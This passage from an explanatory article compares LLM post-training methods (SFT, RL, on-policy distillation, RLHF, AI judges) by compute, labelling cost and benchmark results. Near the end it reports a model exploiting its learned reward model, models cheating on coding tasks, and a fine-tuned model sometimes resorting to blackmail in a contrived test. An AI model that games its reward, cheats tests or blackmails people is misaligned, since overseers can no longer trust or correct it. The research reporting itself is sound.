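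Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. Their LUFFY run scored 3.8 points below the published result, so it may have missed some detail of the original setup. But running the stages in sequence also beat the published LUFFY score by almost 7 points. The SRFT score may be too high, since Lv and colleagues got only 44.2% with their own implementation of the method. Ding and colleagues' comparison also favored running the stages in sequence.

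The correction did not cover BRIDGE. Chen and colleagues trained their models in verl, so the DeepSpeed bug can't explain BRIDGE's lead. But the only learning rate they give is 0.0000005, a hundredth of the rate Limozin and colleagues used for SFT. If they also used it for SFT, their two-stage baseline was probably weak too.

The blended methods may have done badly on Llama because they imitated too little. Counting repeats, LUFFY trained the model on 64,000 traces over 500 steps, at a learning rate of 0.000001. The corrected SFT run used 138,000 traces and a learning rate fifty times as high. HPT's learning rate was a tenth of the SFT rate. These rates aren't strictly comparable because the losses differ, but SRFT's weak baseline shows how much a low rate can hurt imitation. A model like Llama, which saw less mathematics in pretraining, has more to learn from the traces, so too little imitation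 training hurts it more.

The rewards at the start of RL fit this explanation. After corrected SFT, Qwen began RL with more than 80% of its rollouts correct, a level that the blended methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, never reached in 500 steps. Llama began at about 60% after corrected SFT, while the blended methods started near zero and never passed 30%. However, Limozin and colleagues used the same problems for SFT and RL, so the model had already seen a solution to each problem three times. Part of its high starting reward may come from memory, and RL on new problems would probably start with a lower reward.

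### What the sequence costs

Two of the earlier papers measured GPU time and got opposite results about which approach used less. Yan and colleagues reported 616 GPU-hours for LUFFY and 1,040 for SFT followed by RL. Ma and colleagues reported 584 for LUFFY and 456 for SFT followed by RL. The length of the RL stage probably explains much of the difference, since Yan and colleagues ran 500 steps after SFT and Ma and colleagues ran 300.

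Limozin and colleagues compared compute instead of chip time, and included their 50-step RL run on Qwen.

| Training | ExaFLOPs | Average on six maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 24.3 | 52.2% |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 36.3 | 55.6% |
| LUFFY, rerun | 66.5 | 46.3% |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 87.6 | 48.8% |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 145 | 57.0% |

The short sequence used a little over half the compute of LUFFY and scored 9 points higher than the rerun and 5.5 points higher than LUFFY's published result. Even if the rollouts stayed at their starting length of about 5,000 tokens for all 50 steps, its total compute would rise only to about 39 exaFLOPs.

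Running the stages in sequence doesn't always take less compute, though. The full run took more than twice as much compute as LUFFY. With these settings, SFT followed by RL takes less compute than LUFFY only if the RL stage is shorter than about 175 steps.

Limozin and colleagues raised the learning rate for the short run but didn't try the same schedule for LUFFY or ReLIFT, so part of the saving may come from the schedule rather than the order of the stages. They tested the short run only on Qwen. Llama gained nearly 10 points from RL after SFT, twice as much as Qwen, and might lose more if RL stopped early.

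Limozin and colleagues did not do a matching run of RL from the base model, but the older papers allow a rough comparison. Yan and colleagues trained the same base model on the same problems with RL alone for 500 steps, and it averaged 45.5% on the same six tests. If its answers averaged 2,200 tokens, as LUFFY's did, that run took about 63 exaFLOPs. Corrected SFT reached 52.2% with 24.3 exaFLOPs. Running RL for longer might not have closed the gap, because the RL-only model's entropy was already close to zero after about 200 steps.

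Ma and colleagues' measurements support the same conclusion. RL from the base model took 320 GPU-hours and averaged 46.9% across five maths benchmarks and one general benchmark. SFT took 64 GPU-hours and averaged 49.0%, even though the DeepSpeed bug had probably weakened it.

All these figures leave out the compute used to generate R1's traces. Generating the 46,000 traces would add at least 14 exaFLOPs by the earlier estimate, which brings corrected SFT to about 38. That is still well below the 63 for RL alone, and the short sequence, at about 50, would take less than LUFFY, which needs the same traces. If a developer had to pay people to write or check the solutions, ReLIFT's need for fewer traces could outweigh its extra compute, at least for models of this size.

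### Blending after a sound supervised stage

Proponents of blended methods presented them as replacements for SFT followed by RL. Limozin and colleagues point out that none of the papers they examined tested blending on a model that had already gone through a sound SFT stage, where it might still help.

Blending would add less, at least on the same problems. With HPT's switch, a model that solves a problem 80% of the time would almost never fall back on imitation. On the problems it still failed, it would be imitating traces it had already imitated three times. Blending seems more likely to help if the developer introduces harder problems during RL, with new traces for those the model can't solve.

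Some developers return to SFT for a whole stage instead of mixing it into each step. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a 1-billion-parameter model, describes a second RL run that brought limited improvement and eventually became unstable. The developers judged that more RL would be inefficient, so they added another SFT stage before a third RL run.

Returning to SFT after RL risks lowering a model's performance. When Fu and colleagues tried it, their model's average maths score fell from 49.4% to 37.4%, although they didn't follow it with more RL. The Limite developers also doubled the maximum context length during the extra SFT stage, from about 65,000 tokens to 131,000, so the later scores don't show how much returning to SFT helped on its own.

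## Distillation from a stronger model in place of reinforcement learning

In most of the experiments described so far, an RL-trained model generated the traces. Limozin and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both used answers from DeepSeek-R1. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team used QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, to generate its cold-start examples. The team's largest Qwen3 model then improved from 70.1% to 85.1% on the 2024 AIME in 170 RL steps. The supervised stage looks cheap with such traces partly because someone else has already paid for the RL that trained the model that generated them.

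Distillation means training a model (the student) on the outputs or probabilities of another (the teacher). If the teacher is good enough, a developer may be able to skip RL.

### DeepSeek's comparison

*DeepSeek-R1* compares distillation with RL on the base model Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one copy with RL alone, for more than 10,000 steps of 512 rollouts each. It trained another with only SFT, for two or three passes over 800,000 examples generated with R1.

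| Benchmark | RL alone | SFT on R1's answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |

The settings allow a rough estimate of the compute. If all the answers averaged 8,000 tokens, RL took about 10,500 exaFLOPs, SFT about 3,100, and writing the examples about 470. At the chip speeds assumed earlier (10% of the theoretical maximum for RL and generation, 23% for SFT), RL would take about 29,000 GPU-hours and distillation, including writing the examples, about 5,000.

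Distillation therefore saved roughly 24,000 GPU-hours, but training R1 itself took 147,000, including R1-Zero and the SFT data. DeepSeek would have to distill about six students of this size to save as many GPU-hours as R1 used. It released six distilled models, but four were smaller than this one. Counting all of R1's compute against them would overstate what they required, though, because DeepSeek would have trained R1 anyway as its main product. Anyone else can download R1 without paying for its training.

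The RL run had no cold start, so the experiment compares distillation with RL alone, not with SFT followed by RL. RL from a base model also works badly when the model is small. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models did not meaningfully improve AIME scores. A later attempt with Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% after about 10,000 steps. The 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 55.5%, although it started from a newer base model.

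### Letting the teacher score the student's answers

SFT on a fixed set of traces is off-policy distillation, which gives the student no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher only reads them, giving the probability it would have assigned to each token. Training then reduces a quantity called the reverse KL divergence:

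reverse KL = average of log(student's probability / teacher's probability), over the student's answers

This is the formula used earlier to measure drift, with the teacher in place of the base model. In practice, the software usually gives each token a score and uses it where RL would use the advantage:

score = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose a problem asks for the speed of a train that covers 120 km in 1.5 hours. The student should divide, but it writes "120 × 1.5 = 180". With invented probabilities, the scores might be:

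| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| × | 60% | 3% | −3.00 |
| 1.5 | 90% | 85% | −0.06 |
| = | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| 180 | 97% | 96% | −0.01 |

The reverse KL for this answer is the average of the scores with the sign reversed, or 0.61. Nearly all of it comes from the multiplication sign, where the student went wrong. The final answer is also wrong, but it gets almost no penalty because it follows from the earlier tokens. If one of four rollouts had succeeded, GRPO would give all five tokens here the same advantage of −0.58, including the harmless ones.

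*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, gives an example in which a small Qwen model gets a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan wrong because it treats the question as pure arithmetic. The larger teacher model mainly penalizes the tokens that begin the wrong lines of reasoning, and it doesn't penalize the wrong final answer.

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, it carries only 0.08 bits on average. The teacher scores every token, so the amount of information can grow with the length of the answer. Most of these scores carry little information because the student and teacher already give the tokens similar probabilities, but the rest show where the student's predictions need to change.

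The teacher's scores also provide a training signal when every rollout fails, whereas GRPO does not. They don't require a group of rollouts for each problem, a known correct answer, or even a finished rollout. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on a single maths problem for 20 steps, with 256 rollouts per step, and the model came close to the teacher's performance.

The student needs 8ND of compute per rollout, as in RL, and scoring the rollout with a teacher k times the student's size adds 2kND. A teacher four times as large therefore doubles the total to 16ND. Time increases proportionally less than compute because the teacher can process all the tokens at once. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that replacing one 4-billion-parameter teacher with three scoring models, one of them twice as large, made each step only 20% longer. Generating the student's rollouts took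 most of the time.

On-policy distillation still needs a supervised stage. The teacher can score only what the student writes, so it can't teach an approach the student never tries. SFT on the teacher's answers can introduce such an approach.

### Qwen's GPU-hours

The Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with RL on an 8-billion-parameter model that it had already fine-tuned on teachers' answers. Both runs used only maths and coding problems.

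| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teachers' answers | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | not reported |
| Then RL | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave higher scores than RL and took 1,800 GPU-hours, a tenth as many. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $3,600 instead of about $35,800. These figures don't include training the teachers, which were larger Qwen3 models that had gone through two RL stages. The Qwen team could spread that cost over six smaller models, and it wanted to release the large ones anyway.

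Distillation also raised pass@64, from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 AIME and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 exam, while RL left both scores unchanged. The Qwen team takes this as evidence that distillation widened the range of solutions the student could find. But each year's exam has 30 problems, so each increase is one more problem solved.

### What the Thinking Machines ratios count

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce Qwen's result. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 problems with solutions by QwQ-32B, which brought the model to 60% on the 2024 AIME. It then compared two ways of reaching 70%:

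| Stage | AIME 2024 | Student's exaFLOPs | Teacher's exaFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 400,000 problems | 60% | 380 | 850 |
| Then more SFT, up to 2 million problems | about 70% (extrapolated) | 1,500 | 3,400 |
| Or then 150 steps of on-policy distillation | 70% | 82 | 84 |

The company gives three ratios for the saving. The lowest, 9, compares the student's compute for the extra SFT (1,500) with the student's and teacher's compute for on-policy distillation (166). It leaves out the compute the teacher used to write its solutions, which is reasonable if someone has published them. Including that compute raises the ratio to about 30. The third ratio, 18, estimates the saving in GPU-hours, where the teacher's scoring takes relatively little time. Leaving the scoring out gives about the same ratio.

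These ratios exclude the compute used to train the teacher. They also exclude supervised training on the first 400,000 problems, which took more compute than on-policy distillation. Counting that supervised stage in both routes lowers the saving to a factor of 3.4 if the compute for generating the solutions is left out, and 4.4 if it is included. Most of the compute in the distillation route went to the supervised stage, so a smaller SFT dataset that prepared the student equally well could save more than any further improvement in distillation.

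The comparison with RL is weaker because Thinking Machines Lab didn't run RL in this experiment. It took Qwen's figure of 17,920 GPU-hours for RL and judged that to be about as much compute as SFT on 2 million problems. It also used Qwen3-8B as the teacher but counted compute as if the teacher were the 32-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-8B is Qwen's finished version of the same base model, so the student was learning to match an existing model of its own size.

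In a separate experiment, Thinking Machines Lab compared RL and distillation directly. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps. Distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, so the company estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less compute overall.

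The RL run produced the teacher in this experiment, so a developer who wanted only one such model would have to pay for the RL and then another 1% to 2% for distillation. Thinking Machines Lab's explanation is that RL spends most of its compute searching for a good strategy, and that teaching the strategy to another model once it is found takes far less.

### Developers without a stronger teacher

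A company with the best model has no stronger model to distill from. Its competitors may also have trouble distilling from it, because on-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities and companies with closed models often hide the reasoning that SFT would imitate. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) offers a partial workaround for tasks with many steps by showing that a student can learn from the teacher's actions alone.

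A higher-scoring model isn't necessarily a useful teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the teacher must reason in a way compatible with the student's and have abilities the student hasn't already encountered in training. Teachers from the same family with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters could be practically indistinguishable to a student.

Developers without a better model can try having the model teach itself. The teacher is the same model with the solution in its prompt, so it should give better scores than the student could. But Kaur, Ri and colleagues found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) that this made reasoning models worse. Across five Qwen3 and OLMo models, accuracy on competition maths fell by up to 17% in relative terms.

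Weaker teachers may still help if RL continues alongside them. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) combines automatic checks of the student's answers with the direction in which training had changed the teachers. The student averaged 58.8% on four tasks, against 44.7% for the teachers and 47.7% for a model trained with RL on all four tasks together. Ordinary on-policy distillation quickly reached the teachers' average and then stopped improving. The extra gain depended on a reward, so this method guides RL rather than replacing it.

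### Merging specialists

In 2026, developers found another use for on-policy distillation that doesn't need a stronger general model. They train separate specialists in subjects such as maths, coding and tool use, then distill them all into one student. Lambert traces the approach to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and says that the latest GPT models also use it. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that the student matched or exceeded the best specialist in most areas.

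*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation entirely replaced the stage of RL on mixed tasks. But DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, each with SFT and then RL (GRPO). RL therefore moved earlier in the process, still after SFT. DeepSeek says that distillation avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixed RL or with averaging the specialists' parameters.

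Other developers use the method in different ways:

| Model | Teachers | How the developers use distillation |
|---|---|---|
| *Motif 3* (2026) | Seven specialists, six of them trained with GRPO | Starts from the general SFT model, with no other reward |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) | Twelve specialists | Matches the teachers' probabilities for every possible token |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) | General and agentic specialists | Two rounds, with some new teachers built from the first merged model |
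| *GLM-5* (2026) | Checkpoints from earlier training stages | Final stage, to recover skills that later RL had weakened |

Not all models are trained this way. Nvidia used the method for Nemotron 3.5 Super but not for Lightning, the model released alongside it, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). *CoT-Proxy* describes a 2026 recipe for Kimi that combines large-scale generation of agent data with a joint RL stage.

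Adding specialists doesn't increase the compute needed for distillation itself. One teacher scores each answer, so, as Solar's developers point out, the teachers' total compute depends on the number of answers, not the number of teachers. Training the specialists can take more compute, though, since each may need its own SFT and RL runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model with two specialists, notes that developers can train and evaluate each one independently. If a coding run fails, they don't necessarily have to repeat the maths run.

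Developers also disagree about how much information to take from the teacher. In the train example, the score for the multiplication sign shows that it was a bad choice, but not that division was the right one. Comparing the probabilities of all tokens would show both. DeepSeek found that scoring only the tokens the student wrote produced noisy updates and often made training unstable, so it used the full comparison. With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, storing them would take too much memory, so its software saves a compact internal state and recalculates the probabilities when needed. Motif's developers had software for the full comparison but chose the simpler method of scoring only the student's tokens.

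Developers can also merge the specialists' parameters before distillation. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges five specialists in image tasks to give the student a strong starting point, then uses the same specialists as the student's teachers. Both steps are possible because all five come from one base model and so share an architecture and a vocabulary.

For specialists like these, the distillation training might be unnecessary. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calculates the merged parameters directly, one layer at a time, after running each specialist on a few hundred of its own answers. The merged model was more accurate on average than either of the two specialists. This could remove most of the cost of merging, but the specialists would still need to be trained.

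### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Distilled students can still gain from RL. After SFT on its teachers' answers, Qwen's student gained 12.6 points on the 2024 AIME from RL. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model gained 13.5 points on the same exam when Nvidia trained it further with RL. Before RL, both students had learned only from fixed answers. Neither experiment shows whether RL needed fewer steps than it would have after SFT on other data.

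There is less evidence about RL after on-policy distillation. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a small Meta model that was distilled from the larger Muse Spark between SFT and RL. Its developers found that this consistently gave better results after RL than going straight from SFT to RL. This supports the claim that distillation raises the final score, but the extra stage also takes compute, so the total compute could be higher or lower.

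On-policy distillation could also leave RL less variety to reinforce, because a student that copies one teacher closely may give up other methods. Reverse KL favors the answers in which the teacher is most confident, and Solar's developers report that the student's entropy fell during distillation but didn't collapse. To test whether this weakens RL, researchers could distill one copy of a model from fixed answers and another on-policy, stop when their accuracy is equal, and give both the same RL.

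## Human preferences as the reward

In most of the experiments so far, a program could check the final answer. No program can check whether a letter of complaint has the right tone, so for such tasks developers usually rely on people's preferences. A better SFT dataset could then reduce both the compute needed for RL and the number of labels people have to provide.

### From comparisons to a reward

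*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that hired labelers wrote. The resulting SFT model then wrote several answers to each prompt in a larger set, and the labelers ranked those answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

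OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these choices. It used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

loss for one pair = −log(chance given to the answer that people chose)

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives A an 82% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.20 if the labeler chose A and 1.70 if the labeler chose B, so training changes the scores most when the prediction was wrong. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. OpenAI chose the constant that made the labelers' own answers average zero.

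RL then trains the SFT model to maximize

objective = average of [reward − β × log(current model's probability / SFT model's probability)]

over the current model's answers. The average of the logarithm is the drift from earlier, measured here from the SFT model, and β sets how heavily it counts. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned only from answers like those people compared. Without it, the model could drift toward odd answers that get high scores they don't deserve.

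The quality of the SFT data therefore matters in three ways. SFT models wrote most of the answers that people compared, and the SFT model is both the reference for the penalty and the starting point for RL.

### What InstructGPT cost

About 40 contractors provided the labels. The table converts OpenAI's compute figures for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, into exaFLOPs.

| Stage | Prompts and human labels | ExaFLOPs |
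|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of GPT-3 | None | 314,000 |
| SFT | 13,000 prompts with written answers | 423 |
| Reward model | 33,000 prompts with 4 to 9 ranked answers | not reported |
| RL | 31,000 prompts without labels | 5,180 |

RL took 12 times as much compute as SFT, but the two together took less than 2% as much as pretraining. At $2 per GPU-hour, the RL run would now cost about $29,000 with chips running at 10% of their theoretical speed, and the SFT run about $1,000 with chips running at 23%. The cost ratio is larger than the compute ratio because SFT uses chips more efficiently.

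The rankings probably cost more than the written answers. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a person to write an answer and $0.67 to compare two. At those prices, the written answers would cost $6,500 to $13,000. If ranking four answers takes as long as three comparisons and ranking nine takes as long as eight, the rankings would cost between $66,000 and $177,000. OpenAI's actual costs were probably higher, since it screened its labelers and worked closely with them.

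On these assumptions, needing 8% to 22% fewer rankings would save as much money as halving the RL run. As with human checking of traces, compute accounts for a larger share of the cost for larger models and longer runs.

### The answers that people compare

If the SFT model is weak, labelers spend much of their time ranking poor answers against each other. The reward model learns little from these rankings about the good answers that RL should produce. Better SFT data would reduce this wasted effort.

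Better fine-tuning data could also make the answers so alike that people can hardly tell them apart. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 2 means that 88% of people prefer the better answer, and a majority vote of three labelers will identify it at least 95% of the time. With a gap of 0.2, only 55% prefer it, and reaching the same accuracy takes about 270 labelers. A reward model learns from many prompts at once, so it doesn't need that many labelers for each pair, but it still needs more labels when the answers are nearly the same. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons, so many pairs were already close.

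A model also can't learn a distinction from labels if the answers don't contain it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined two popular preference datasets and found that the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in length, tone and style, but took much the same stance on contested issues such as immigration. More labels on such pairs would not change a model's stance. Each label should therefore be more useful if the SFT model writes several different good answers than if it writes the same one every time.

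If a developer improves the SFT data after collecting human comparisons, the reward model was trained on answers that the new model no longer produces. The developer may then have to pay for new comparisons, which would raise the cost of labeling.

### The reference that the penalty protects

The objective has an exact solution, which shows how much the SFT model limits the result:

chance of an answer after RL = SFT model's chance × e^(reward/β) / constant

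The constant makes the chances add up to 1. Suppose the SFT model gives one of two answers, and the reward model scores the better one 2 points higher. The model's chance of giving the better answer changes as follows:

| SFT model's chance | After RL, β = 1 | After RL, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 36% |
| 20% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 88% | 98% |

RL approaches these end points, so running it for longer doesn't raise them, but better SFT data does. To raise them without better data, a developer would have to weaken the penalty, which gives the model more room to exploit mistakes in the reward model. At this point, better SFT data mainly improves the final model and doesn't save labels or compute.

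Bhatia and colleagues tested how strongly the SFT model limits change during RL, using 9,453 prompts that each had one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO, the RL algorithm used for InstructGPT. On immigration, the model's average probability of taking a supportive stance changed by 0.00 when the training favored support and by −0.02 when it favored opposition. A weaker penalty for departing from the SFT model allowed larger changes.

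They also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs. DPO raised the probability of support by 0.53 when the labels favored support, but moved the model only partway toward opposition when the labels favored that. DPO also keeps the model close to its SFT version, so the result depends on both the algorithm and how strongly it applies this constraint.

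### Where RL starts

RL can start from a weaker model when the reward comes from human preferences than when it comes from an automatic check, because a reward model gives almost any two answers different scores. SFT still reduces the amount of RL needed, but there is less reason to expect the large compute savings it can bring on very hard maths problems.

If SFT makes the answers too similar, the model may learn mostly from the reward model's errors. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so two answers with scores of 2.00 and 2.01 get the same advantages as two with scores of 0 and 4.

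OpenAI trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 passes over the data. The loss on held-out examples began to rise after one pass, but further passes raised both the scores the reward model gave and people's ratings. OpenAI chose the final SFT model by its reward score, which is much like choosing a reasoning model by pass@1 and has the same weakness. Ouyang and colleagues don't compare RL from different SFT checkpoints.

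### Splitting a budget between examples and comparisons

There is little direct evidence on whether better SFT data makes RLHF cheaper. Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field lacks a systematic comparison of the two stages. Raghavendra and colleagues come closest, with more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs. They divided each run's budget of up to 20,000 examples between SFT examples and preference pairs, and used DPO for the pairs. The tasks were summarizing, giving helpful answers, following instructions and solving grade-school maths problems.

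With fewer than 1,000 examples, using all of them for SFT worked best. With more examples, the best results usually came from a little SFT data and a lot of preference data. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. If a written answer costs $1.00 and a preference comparison $0.67, the smaller set costs about $3,800 and the larger one about $18,400.

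Leaving out SFT worked badly, especially in maths. The base model often replied with just a word or a phrase, and DPO penalized it for moving away from that style. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT fixed the format and raised scores on analytical tests such as GSM8K by 15% to 20%. Reducing the penalty without SFT helped only slightly. SFT seems to have helped mainly by providing a better reference model.

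This is good evidence that a few SFT examples can save many preference labels. It is weaker evidence on whether carefully chosen examples save more than ordinary ones, because Raghavendra and colleagues varied the number of SFT examples and not their quality. The preference pairs also came from fixed datasets. In full RLHF, the SFT model would write the answers that people compare, so the experiment leaves out SFT's effect on those answers. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

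### DeepSeek-R1's last 400 steps

DeepSeek used preference rewards only near the end of R1's training. To train the reward model for helpfulness, it collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times. It varied the order of the answers, kept only pairs with a clear winner, and made sure preferred answers weren't longer on average. It trained a second reward model on 106,000 answers labeled safe or unsafe.

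AI judges make preference labels much cheaper. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0011 for each label from GPT-4o. At that price, four judgments on each of the 66,000 pairs would cost about $290, whereas one human comparison per pair would cost about $44,000. Better SFT data can therefore save very little on labeling when AI judges provide the labels.

The scores after each stage show what SFT and preference rewards contributed. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, a language model judges answers to general requests.

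| Stage just completed | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 50.1 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| RL on reasoning | 55.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| SFT on 800,000 examples | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| Final RL, 1,700 steps | 87.6 | 92.3 | 79.8 |

The large SFT stage raised the ArenaHard score by 2.4 points, while the final RL stage raised it by 16.7, so even a very large SFT dataset did not make preference training unnecessary. However, only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps used preference rewards, and DeepSeek doesn't report a score from just before them. The reward model's training labels also came from a judge that used ArenaHard's prompt format, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences. Human voters also liked R1, which in January 2025 shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers.

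DeepSeek kept the preference stage short because the model learned to exploit the reward. In one run, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. A developer can often make up for a weak SFT stage with more RL when a program checks the answers, but more RL with a learned reward can make the model worse. *DeepSeek-R1* says that for tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek used human annotation to create supervised data and ran RL for only hundreds of steps. Better SFT data could save at most those few hundred steps, but it matters more to the quality of the final model because RL has less time to correct flaws in the data.

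*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* argues that preference rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages had made R1's reasoning solid. That is plausible, but DeepSeek didn't test a different order.

### Written policies and AI judges

A developer can also write down what it wants and have a model judge answers against that description. OpenAI did this in deliberative alignment, its safety training for the o-series models. The reward model was given the same written policy that SFT had taught. OpenAI generated the training data automatically, with no human-written answers or reasoning.

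Most of the saving in labels comes from the written policy and the AI judge, not from better SFT examples. SFT probably saves compute, because a model already trained on the policy doesn't have to learn the rules from its scores, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't separate the effects of SFT and RL.

OpenAI used the same reward model to filter the SFT examples and to score answers during RL. If that model applies part of the policy incorrectly, it will let faulty examples into the SFT data and then reward the same fault during RL. A second judge, or a sample of human checks, would be more likely to catch the mistake.

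For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced a simple choice between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe SFT examples that answer fully, give only general guidance, or refuse and suggest an alternative. During RL, two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, and

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose someone asks a question whose answer could help with either a fireworks display or a bomb. A detailed answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal might score 0.2 and 1, for a reward of 0.2. General safety advice with a pointer to professional standards might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it.

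Yuan and colleagues compared the new method with refusal training on two otherwise matched models. The new method made answers to ambiguous requests safer. On malicious requests, it raised the helpfulness of safe answers by more than one point on a four-point scale. But the new method changed both SFT and RL, so the comparison can't show which stage caused the improvements or whether better SFT shortened RL.

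Written policies are also cheaper to revise. For this method, OpenAI changed its rules on wrongdoing from refusing any request for instructions to judging how much an answer would help someone do harm. It can generate new examples and scores from the written policy, whereas with human labels it might have had to pay people to judge many of the same answers again.

Judging takes compute, though. Suppose the judge is as large as the model being trained, the written policy has 5,000 tokens and the answer has 1,000. Reading both takes 12,000 FLOPs per parameter, compared with 8,000 to generate the answer and train on it. Software can process the written policy once and reuse the result, which reduces the judge's compute to a little over 2,000 FLOPs per parameter, or more if the judge writes out its own reasoning.

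### Whether faults in the SFT data survive

RL with an automatic check of the final answer repaired most of the damage from faulty arithmetic in the SFT data. Many other faults don't affect the final answer. If a model solves a maths problem correctly but wrongly insists that the year can't be 2026, it still gets full marks. A reward from human preferences can discourage this habit only if people see it in the answers they compare and mark it down.

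Bhatia and colleagues tracked such habits through both stages. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on two common SFT datasets, neither of which was meant to teach opinions, and asked them 550 questions about contested topics. Fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations with mostly neutral answers, raised a Llama model's probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a synthetic dataset with mostly supportive answers, raised the probability of support by 15 points.

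Preference training on ordinary data then changed the stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, but their figures for abortion, immigration and climate change include shifts of up to 13 points with DPO, 20 with PPO and 27 with a third method, SimPO. Preference training can apparently weaken some of what SFT taught, but developers can't rely on it to remove a particular fault.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in much larger models. It applied only SFT to the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models, which had gone through later stages such as RL. The two groups scored similarly on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on coding tasks. The team had not expected this and warns against assuming that it holds for other model families. RL may still have contributed to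 these behaviors, since SFT data generated by an RL-trained teacher model can transfer the teacher's behavior.

Faults in SFT data are hard to remove. Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the open Olmo 3 dataset. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both behaviors largely disappeared when the model was trained on the dataset's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

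The team then looked for the examples responsible. For the confusion about dates, it picked out 734 prompts where either set of answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the original ones removed the confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and 540 role-play prompts. When bad examples are deleted, the model seems to pick up the same behavior from related ones, while good answers to the same prompts teach it what to do instead.

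Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents that described chosen traits and then on conversations that demonstrated them. Training on the conversations led the model to show the traits even in unfamiliar situations.

Using another model to write 734 new answers costs almost nothing, far less than paying people for enough comparisons to discourage the habit through RLHF. Finding the right prompts costs more than writing the answers, because the team had to fine-tune the model again to test each guess.
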